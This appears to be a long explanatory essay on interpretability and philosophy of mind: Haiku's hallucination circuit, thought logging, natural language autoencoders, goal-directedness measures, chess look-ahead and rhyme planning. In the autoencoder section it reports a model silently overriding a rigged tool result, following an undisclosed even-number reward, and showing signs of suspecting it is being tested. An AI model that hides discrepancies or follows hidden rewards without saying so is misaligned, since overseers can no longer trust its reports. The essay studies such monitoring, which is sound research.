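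In the Batkin case, the chat format activates the "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. "Unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be active by default when a name appears, strengthen them. Other features push Haiku towards naming a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger. In the Jordan case, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" and the "unfamiliar name" features. This removes the push towards an apology, so Haiku answers "Basketball".

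The researchers found a hallucination that fits this account. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, it wrote that it could not confidently name one. Some "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. The researchers then changed the features and recorded what Haiku wrote.

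| Question | Usual reply | Change | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Apology | Strengthen "known answer" | A seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Strengthen "unfamiliar name" | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Batson | Apology | Strengthen "known answer" | An invented answer |
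| A paper by Karpathy | Wrong title | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually a refusal |

Four of the five results support the account. The third suggests that something else helps keep Haiku answering questions about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal values, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found something similar in another language model, Gemma. Certain directions in its activations indicate whether it recognises an athlete or a film. Pushing the activations along these directions made Gemma refuse questions about names it recognised, or invent facts about names it didn't. They found the directions in the version of Gemma without chat training, but the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training apparently reused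 an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted the later parts of the network that usually carry facts about a name to the end of the sentence. Ferrando and colleagues call these directions a form of self-knowledge, meaning internal representations of the model's own capabilities.

The word "knowledge" may claim too much. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that extends the tests beyond English, reports that Gemma, working in Arabic, confidently puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The steering worked in that case too. Nobody can know something false, so in this case the signal goes with having an answer, whether or not it is true.

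### The same circuit described twice

We can explain the wrong title without any mental vocabulary. Chat formatting activates one group of features, A, which makes an apology more likely. Certain names activate another group, B, which weakens A. Batson's name doesn't activate B, so A stays strong and the reply starts with an apology. Karpathy's name activates B a little, which weakens A enough for a title to become the most likely continuation.

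In the other, shorter description, Haiku assumes it can't answer unless it recognises the name. It recognised Karpathy's name, wrongly thought it knew one of his papers (the "known answer" signal misfired), and made up an answer.

The second description is easier to generalise. Gemma's features are different numbers in different layers, so a list of Haiku's weights doesn't describe Gemma, but "recognises the name" applies to both. Someone who dislikes such words could reply that a purely causal description, "some names trigger a signal that blocks a default refusal", also applies to both. But that description doesn't specify which names. They could be described as "names the model knows about", or as "names that were common in the training text", which makes no reference to minds.

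These two accounts of the signal give different predictions. Suppose a user asks for the shoe size of a famous physicist. If the signal depends on whether Haiku has the answer, it would stay off and Haiku would apologise. If it depends on how common the name is, Haiku would invent a number. The Karpathy case supports the second prediction, though a single case is weak evidence. A and B alone give no prediction about the physicist unless we also specify what activates B. The second description is useful here because it specifies what the signal responds to, and "recognises" describes that more accurately than "knows".

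The bare description also gives no standard for judging that anything went wrong. B weakened A for Karpathy just as it did for Jordan, so in causal terms the circuit worked normally both times. To say that it malfunctioned, we have to say what it is for, and on the usual account that depends on what training selected it to do. Anthropic trained the chat version to avoid invented answers, and that training presumably kept B because it usually lets true answers through. By that standard, B failed in the Karpathy case.

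But the standard doesn't determine which part failed. B was false if it means "I know the answer", but true if it means "this name is familiar", in which case the error came afterwards, when the network treated familiarity as a reason to answer. The same ambiguity arose with the frog, flies and bees. Researchers could make progress by varying familiarity and knowledge of the answer separately, for example by asking unanswerable questions about very famous people, or by asking about an unknown person after stating the answer earlier in the conversation. Comparing Karpathy with Jordan can't settle it, because Jordan is more famous and the question about him is also easier. The Anthropic researchers leave open whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of what it knows or just makes a plausible guess from the name.

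### Chalmers and thought logging

Chalmers thinks that interpreting a network should eventually produce descriptions of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. He calls this goal "propositional interpretability".

Finding a circuit or a list of active concepts isn't enough for this. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a certain group is often denied loans is very different from one that has this as a goal. The label "known answer" has the same weakness. A feature that responds to the idea of knowing an answer could be active when Haiku takes itself to know, when it takes itself not to know, or when it is discussing someone else's knowledge. The interventions helped by showing that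 strengthening the feature makes Haiku answer, as taking itself to know would.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that records an AI system's most relevant attitudes as they change over time. For the Karpathy question, a log might contain the goal of naming a paper, the judgement that Haiku knows one, and the judgement that it is the paper on ImageNet. An engineer could see from this log that the second entry was already false. Chalmers expects at least partial progress towards thought logging to be possible.

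The project descends from the philosophical problem of radical interpretation. In 1974 David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Donald Davidson's version let the interpreter use only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers's version is closer to Lewis's, since it lets the interpreter look at the mechanism.

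*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, revives an old objection to this kind of project. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence equally well, even if the interpreter assumes that the agent is ideally rational. Then there would be no unique sequence of thoughts to log, and the log would depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that Chalmers must either give up the interpretivist approach or justify much stricter constraints.

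The wrong title shows how this could happen. Perhaps Haiku believed that it knew a paper by Karpathy and wanted to be honest, or perhaps it believed that it didn't know one and wanted to look helpful. Haiku would give the same reply either way. Its internal features give some reason to prefer the first explanation. If Haiku were bluffing, we would expect its "can't answer" features to be active and overridden by something else, but they were suppressed. Someone could call the suppression a bluff, but they would then have to say the same about Jordan, where Haiku's answer was right. The objection is therefore much stronger against Davidson's version than against Lewis's. It is still somewhat indeterminate whether to attribute "this name is familiar" or "I know the answer" to Haiku, but a log would be useful even if we couldn't use it to distinguish those two, as long as we could use it to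 rule out bluffing.

### Is content only a gloss?

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024), Grzankowski argues that whether a process is intelligent depends partly on how it runs. The paper criticizes a study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks modelled on psychological tests and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we can reasonably infer that something like adult thinking produced the answer, because we have independent evidence that children's brains resemble adults' brains. We have less evidence of this kind about crows and none about language models, so the same score supports a weaker conclusion about a language model.

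Grzankowski recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to its handler's unintended cues. Haiku's apology about Batkin invites a similar mistake, because it reads as though Haiku had searched its memory and found nothing, as a person would. The circuit suggests that Haiku apologizes by default and that nothing about the name stopped it from doing so.

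But the correct explanation of Clever Hans still describes the horse as attending to something, though to the handler's posture rather than to numbers. Looking inside a system can show that people credited it with the wrong content without showing that it has none. Friedman and Duede's advice to begin with behaviour is compatible with this, since somebody has to notice the behaviour before anyone can explain it.

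The philosopher Frances Egan holds that content, or what a mechanism's states represent, is not part of the description of the mechanism itself. On her view, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes and the steps it takes to compute it. Saying that the mechanism's states represent things in the world adds a "gloss", which people choose to suit their explanatory purposes. In David Marr's theory of early vision, for example, a filter smooths an array of light intensities and finds where they change most sharply. We say that it detects edges because such changes usually occur at the edges of objects. If someone connected the same filter to an ear, it would compute the same function but detect no edges. Egan thinks the gloss is useful because it connects the computation to the ability the theory is meant to explain, in this case seeing.

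On this view, the whole mechanism in Haiku consists of A, B and the numbers that link them, and "known answer" is an interpretation added to it. An engineer with only the numbers could still reproduce every intervention in the table.

Those interventions would be hard to choose without the gloss, though. The researchers decided which features to change by reading the texts that activate them and noticing that the texts had something to do with knowing. Egan could accept this, because it concerns how people discover a mechanism. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs similarly concerned the limits of the person describing them.

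A better objection is that the thing to be explained already involves content. A and B are enough to explain why Haiku printed a certain string of characters. But asking why it hallucinated is asking about a false statement, and nothing in A and B is true or false. The answer has to mention that the title was wrong, that Haiku probably lacked a right one, and that a signal that normally goes with having an answer was active anyway. Egan would put all of this in the gloss and say that glosses exist to answer such questions. The disagreement then seems to be mostly about where the theory of the mechanism ends.

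An explanation of the hallucination needs some standard of correctness, but it doesn't need the word "knows". It is enough to say that the network responds to familiar names as if it had facts about them, without suggesting that Haiku consulted its knowledge and misjudged it.

### How much experiments can settle

Egan's view assumes a definite mechanism underneath the gloss. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if they can map its activations onto the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the variables would. Most use only simple linear mappings, but the definition doesn't require this.

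In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. They demonstrated this with language models that couldn't do a task because their weights were still random. These models matched an algorithm for the task perfectly when the mappings were flexible enough. The researchers call this the "non-linear representation dilemma". If they allow only linear mappings, they may miss whatever a network encodes in another way, but if they allow any mapping, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. To allow some non-linear mappings and rule out others, they need some independent reason to believe that networks store information in one form and not another.

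Li and colleagues had guarded against a small version of this problem by also probing an untrained Othello network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, think such false discoveries are common. The title refers to neuroscientists who showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues say that probes, feature-finding tools and even causal analyses can likewise give plausible explanations of random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against explicit alternatives.

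He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs. Their central quantity, *D*\*, is the average amount of information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, an experimenter who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim needs on average at least

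log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so if *D*\* is 0.1 the experiment needs at least 30 trials.

They built two small networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other they form a simple chain. For tests that only set the input and read the output, *D*\* is exactly zero. Recording a single internal unit favoured the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Behaviour can therefore give no evidence about which mechanism produces it, even when nobody has trained the system to hide anything.

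Real language models also differ inside while behaving alike. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. Each model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and all six were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, the parts that move information between words, to carry the answer, while two were enough in each of the others. He and colleagues also tested seven larger models, where they established 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that they had registered in advance.

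These results show that a finite experiment can establish whether B really weakens A in Haiku. They help less with what B means. In the sentence-completion experiments, the researchers started from a variable they had named, the answer, and found which heads carry it. To decide in this way whether B means "familiar name" or "known answer", researchers would first need the two meanings to predict different results after an intervention.

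### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a shift towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction. The team made this change partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" (Lindsey's quotation marks) when it acted. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough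 to be the main line of defence.

An earlier way of translating, used in *LatentQA*, was to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This requires training examples in which somebody already knows what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy predicts the activation from the description alone. They train both copies to make the predicted activation as close as possible to the original.

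Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* is frank about why. Nobody knows which thoughts an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, and the developers therefore count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They measure accuracy by the share of the variation that the rebuilt activations capture:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of the original from the mean)

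Rebuilding the mean activation every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description could help with reconstruction without being true. The two copies might develop a private code in which the order of the paragraphs carries information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. But the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and these did not become rarer as the reconstructions improved. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a specific source that wasn't in the passage. Claims were more often right when they were about general themes rather than details, or when they appeared at several neighbouring words. The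 researchers could check these claims against the text, but there is no such text for checking claims about what the model thinks.

They therefore looked for other kinds of support. In one test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and a graph of its features supported this. References to deception appeared in the translation only at the word where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

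In another test, the model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rewards for even numbers in the translation to penalties, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's activations at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the translation captured something the model was using, because the effect went in the direction the edited words implied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the edit changed the model's beliefs, but one could equally say it changed the information about rewards that the model was using.

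They also used the translations to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They write that the model's true belief is unobservable, so they checked the translations by varying the circumstances. For instance, a more realistic scenario should make the model less inclined to think it is being tested, and the translations did mention testing less often. Even when looking inside the model, this check still requires assuming what a sensible model would believe in each situation, as Davidson's interpreter does.

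Among 50 conversations from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, the method flagged two as showing suspicion of a test. Both were about designing tests. The translations may well have been right that the idea of a test was active in the model, but that doesn't mean the model believed it was being tested. Chalmers thinks a thought log should record attitudes such as belief, which are different from active concepts.

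## Are a chess network and a rhyming chatbot trying to do anything?

Chalmers's thought log would record a system's goals as well as its beliefs, but we can easily credit a thing with a goal it doesn't have. A rock of the right size, for example, can block a pipe as well as a plumber could. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls such a rock "accidentally optimal" and proposes a behavioural definition of an agent that excludes it.

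They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. Unlike McCarthy's test for deliberate action, which varied the machine's intentions, this test varies the effects of the system's actions, so nobody has to identify its intentions first.

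### The mouse and the thermostat

Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, and 25% of the time the mouse slips in the direction opposite to the one it chose. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. An experimenter can change either the cheese or the ice. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap. The mouse should then go left, once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. The ice is the more revealing test. A mouse that simply heads for wherever the cheese usually is would pass the test with the cheese, but would keep going right on the slippier ice.

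A thermostat is hard to classify as an agent or a non-agent. Suppose somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most networks trained by trial and error the same way. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network can't adapt, but retraining it in a changed environment would produce different behaviour. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment fits this view because it includes factors in a system's training as well as in the system itself.

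Fixed weights matter less for a language model, because its prompt can contain new information about the world. If someone tells a coding agent that the "delete" command now only archives files, and the agent switches to another command, it has adapted without retraining.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

A different measure builds on Dennett's intentional stance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG, as the amount by which a goal predicts behaviour better than chance. For a single choice among *N* options, it is

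MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[log *m*<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*)] + log *N*

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is what it does, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The model *m*<sub>β</sub> describes an imaginary pursuer of the goal, which chooses each option with a probability proportional to e<sup>β*U*</sup>, where *U* is the value of that option's outcome. If β is 0, the pursuer chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The measure uses whichever β fits best, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score.

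Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best fit is β = log 2, which makes the pursuer's chance of going towards the cheese 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A coin flip would give −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a goal, good or bad, is an accident. They note that anyone who dislikes the result can add a minus sign.

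They also tried the measure on simulated systems that cross a grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the score for reaching it fell, even though the systems still behaved optimally. More ways of moving reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it.

A working thermostat gets the maximum score on this measure, 0.69, like the perfect mouse, because it has two options and always takes the one that brings the room closer to its setting. After the rewiring it always takes the worse option, and still scores 0.69 unless someone adds the minus sign. The two behavioural definitions give different results for the thermostat because MEG describes what a system does in the circumstances where somebody measured it, while Kenton and colleagues ask what it would do in others. Their question seems closer to what people mean by "trying". MacDermott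 and colleagues themselves suggest that changing a system's circumstances might distinguish its true goals from ones that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

MEG also depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. Anything that behaves in a fixed way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it prints would be pointless. If researchers leave out the outcome that a system aims at, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside a network could eventually help with both problems.

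*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes one connection between a system's behaviour and what is inside it. In its example, a doctor treats patients for diseases that researchers can't observe directly. The researchers intervene on the diseases, for instance by curing one, and record how the doctor's treatments adapt. From these records they can reconstruct how common the diseases are and which one causes the other. In simulations this worked well even when some treatments were not the best ones. A system that adapts well to enough changes must therefore carry information about causes and effects. That information might still be scattered across separate entries, as in Block's lookup table, with no single state that stands for a disease.

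### A chess network that looks ahead

Most chess programs search by brute force, trying out moves and replies before they choose. Leela Chess Zero combines such a search with a neural network that suggests promising moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives one position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could do this by recognising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once, or by working out what would happen next.

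Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 hard puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White must give up a knight by moving it to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the only reason the knight's move makes sense. The researchers looked for signs of the third move (the rook's, in this example) in the network's activations.

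A probe predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed for reasons the weaker network mostly missed. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. In other experiments they blocked the flow of information between squares. The effects below are for a correct first move that starts with a probability of 50%.

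| Intervention | New probability of the correct move |
|---|---|
| Replace activations on the square where the third move lands (layer 10) | 13% on average |
| Do the same on the most influential of 61 other squares | 37% on average |
| Block one link, from the third move's square to the first move's | 18% or less in over 10% of puzzles |
| Block what the third move's piece could do from its new square | 18% or less in 60% of puzzles tested |

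The third result is remarkable because the researchers set just one of about 1.5 million numbers of the same kind to zero. The fourth suggests that the network works out some of the consequences of having, say, a rook on h4. Together the results are strong evidence that the network chooses the first move partly because of what the third move would achieve.

The evidence covers only hard positions that the network gets right. In easier positions, the network may rely on pattern recognition, as human players often do. Jenner and colleagues tested whether it looks ahead along one line of play, but not whether it compares several, and they do not have a full account of its algorithm.

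It's also unclear what the network would be trying to do. Its training data came from games in which an earlier version of Leela had searched for good moves, so its aim could be to win or to match the search program's choices. Christiano's warning against equating a system's motive with its training objective applies here. Testing the network on positions where the search program is known to blunder would help distinguish these aims, since a network that aims to win should sometimes play better than the program.

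The trained network probably isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. If the rules changed so that rooks moved like bishops, the network would keep making the same moves until someone retrained it. But it does respond when an extra pawn would spoil the checkmate, and that pawn also changes what the knight's move achieves. The way the researcher sets up the causal model determines whether this counts as adapting to different effects or just responding to a different position.

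### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might write most of a line of verse and look for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. When they asked it to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

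Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line also changed, to words that led up to "habit". They also injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. Steering Haiku this way changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", it normally wrote about "the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines make sense and build up to their endings, so the word chosen at the line break shaped the rest of the line even when it didn't rhyme with "light".

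Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed planned words in the rest, or Haiku may sometimes write without planning ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that finding a future word in a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its outputs far in advance, but the model needs no plan. To count as planning, the representation must cause the model to print the word later, and it must also cause the model to write something beforehand that prepares for the word. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from printing "Austin" later. But it would still print "is" next, so the second condition isn't met.

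They tested the second condition with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to print "an" if it is going to print "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied, the largest, with 14 billion weights, used "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always printed "a". Removing the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying those features by five greatly improved models that had been getting it wrong.

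The same models did little planning in couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often had a rhyme ready in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the rhyme shaped the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The disagreement may be partly about standards. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates places where researchers can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes it, and counts only the second kind as causally active.

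Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result on four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Steering affected the rhyme only when applied at the last token before the rhyme, not at the line break. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from an almost identical poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

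Jacopin doesn't regard this as a refutation, because the models are much smaller than Haiku and the search for features worked differently. But the last test didn't rely on finding the right features, so it is good evidence that these small models settle on a rhyme late. Readers can't tell from a finished couplet alone whether the model planned its ending or improvised it.

### Bratman's marks of intention

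Choosing a word in advance and writing towards it sounds like intending to use it. Bratman, whose distinction between belief and acceptance Friedman and Duede use, also developed an influential theory of intention. You can want both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight, but if you intend to eat the cake, you have settled the matter. Bratman emphasises this commitment and its stability, meaning that people don't reopen the question without a good reason. Carruthers, in *The Will*, describes intentions as self-sustaining and fairly resistant to temptation. Intentions also fit into wider plans. If you intend to go abroad next summer, you need to buy tickets, and you shouldn't also agree to work at home then.

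The philosopher Iwan Williams has assessed language models against five marks of intention, counting commitment and stability as one. He explains the marks on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. He considered two kinds of internal representation: features, like the one for "rabbit", and "function vectors", which represent a task that a model has picked up from examples. A function vector for opposites would lead the model to follow "rich, poor, young, old, up" with "down". Friedman and Duede summarise the results.

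| Mark | What it requires | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to make something happen, not to describe how things are | Plausibly |
| Distance in time | It can concern later outcomes | Yes, at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | Many different actions could fulfil it | Yes |
| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration | Doubtful |
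| Planning | It constrains other intentions and calls for means to its end | Doubtful |

Williams doubts that the models commit to a choice, because the option they didn't choose keeps influencing what they write. A model that is going to end a line with "hat" often writes a line that would suit "cat" just as well. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are not the human kind. In the abstract on PhilPeople, he calls the overall result mixed, and on the podcast he suggests that the question may have no clean yes-or-no answer.

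Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind, and often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves the alternative open. That is true, but a Plan B presupposes a Plan A that the person would stick to unless something went wrong. Finding both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break doesn't show whether Haiku had ranked them. A better test would be to let Haiku write half the line, insert a word that makes "rabbit" awkward but still possible, and see whether it returns to "rabbit" or ends the line with whatever is now easiest. This would test behaviour, as Friedman and Duede recommend, though choosing which words to try would depend on the work on features.

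Stability is also hard to judge in a language model, because the activations at the line break don't change once the model has computed them. Later tokens can use or override them. So "rabbit" stays available for the whole line, but not because the model resisted reconsidering it.

The chess network does worse on these marks than Haiku, even though its look-ahead is more impressive. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position and keeps nothing from one turn to the next. After Black takes the knight, the network has to find the rook's move to h4 again from the new position. It has no commitment that lasts beyond a single choice, and no wider plans for the choice to fit into.

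But trying doesn't always require intentions of this kind. Someone who sticks out a hand to catch a falling glass is trying to catch it, even though they planned nothing. It may be enough that a system selects an action because of the outcome it would bring about. In this weaker sense, it seems fair to say that the chess network is trying to reach the checkmate when it gives up the knight, and that Haiku is trying to end its line with "rabbit". It is much less certain that either intends to do so.

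### Reflexes and failed plans

The behavioural and internal-representation readings can differ on a system that reaches a goal by reflex. Imagine a second chess network that gives up the knight because the position resembles thousands of others in which a sacrifice worked, without representing anything about the rook. If it played the same moves as the first network in every position, the two would score the same on every behavioural measure, so on the behavioural reading either both are trying to win or neither is. Only the first network, however, chooses its move because of what it will lead to, which is what the internal-representation reading requires.

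In practice their moves would probably differ somewhere. A reflex that depends on resemblance should fail when a small change, such as adding a pawn that guards h4, spoils the checkmate but leaves the position looking much the same. Jenner and colleagues used this idea when they chose alterations that the weaker network mostly missed. This behavioural test gives good evidence about the mechanism.

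Acting by reflex doesn't rule out trying, though. A tennis player returns a serve too quickly to think ahead and is still trying to win the point. We say so partly because the player would stop if the umpire called the serve out, and partly because the player spent years practising in order to win. The second chess network's training is something like that practice, since it kept whatever led to good moves. For the thermostat, the equivalent is its designers' work. Kenton and colleagues' definition sensibly makes the answer depend on whether the process that produced the reflex is included, but it leaves that choice to whoever applies it.

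The readings can also conflict when a system plans and fails. Hanna and Ameisen's middle-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, often wrote "a" instead of "an" before a word such as "accountant". When they failed, they had some features for the planned word, but far fewer than when they succeeded. Strengthening those features usually corrected the article, so the models had a tendency towards "an" that was too weak to determine the output. In chess, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override a network's look-ahead, so a network may work out a line of play and then play a different move.

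A measure based on results can miss such attempts. Suppose half the sentences in a test need "a" and half need "an", and a model prints "a" every time. Its MEG score for matching the article to the noun is exactly 0, whether it has no planned word or has one but its habit of printing "a" always overrides the plan. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't mean there is none. People say that someone "tried and failed" when they had an aim and made some effort towards it but didn't succeed, so the internal-representation reading fits ordinary usage better here.

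A behavioural test can detect some of the difference by measuring probabilities instead of looking at the printed word. If the probability of "an" rises from 2% to 30% when the coming noun starts with a vowel, the planned word is having an effect, even though the model still prints "a". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies a language model that has to find its way across a grid, comparing its moves with the best possible ones and examining its internal representations. This could help to distinguish a model heading for the wrong square from one heading for the right square and getting lost.

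## Did the self-driving car hit the pedestrian by accident?

An accident is the reverse of a failed attempt, because the outcome happens without being intended. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for sorting simulated traffic collisions into "intentional" and "accidental" ones (the paper's quotation marks). Investigators could use it after a crash without looking inside the program that drove the car. Some older AI programs stored an explicit list of intentions that anyone could read in the code, but a neural network has no such list.

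In the example, a car drives along a 60-metre street towards a crosswalk. Part of the road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. A pedestrian starts to cross, and the car hits them. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops the method and describes the simulated drivers in more detail.

### The best and worst possible drivers

The model represents the street as a set of states. Each state specifies the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position, how slippery the road is and whether the truck is there. At each step the driver, which is always a program here, brakes, accelerates or coasts, and the model gives the probability of every state that could follow. On dry road, braking slows the car by 1 or 2 metres per second, but on the slippery part it may do nothing. The pedestrian moves partly at random, but tends to use the crosswalk and avoid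 the car. The model has about 120,000 states, and a driver is any rule that assigns an action to each state.

Software can then calculate three probabilities from any state: the highest chance of a collision that any driver could achieve (P<sub>max</sub>), the lowest (P<sub>min</sub>), and the chance with the actual driver (P). Two quantities follow from these:

agency = P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>

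intention quotient = (P − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>)

Agency is how much driving could change the outcome. The intention quotient ranges from 0, if the driver does as much as any driver could to avoid a collision, to 1, if it does as much as any could to cause one. The comparison excludes drivers that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because almost any moving car would look dangerous beside a stationary one.

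The agency of a whole sequence of states is the average of the states' agencies. The sequence's quotient is also an average, weighted by each state's agency. The numbers below are invented.

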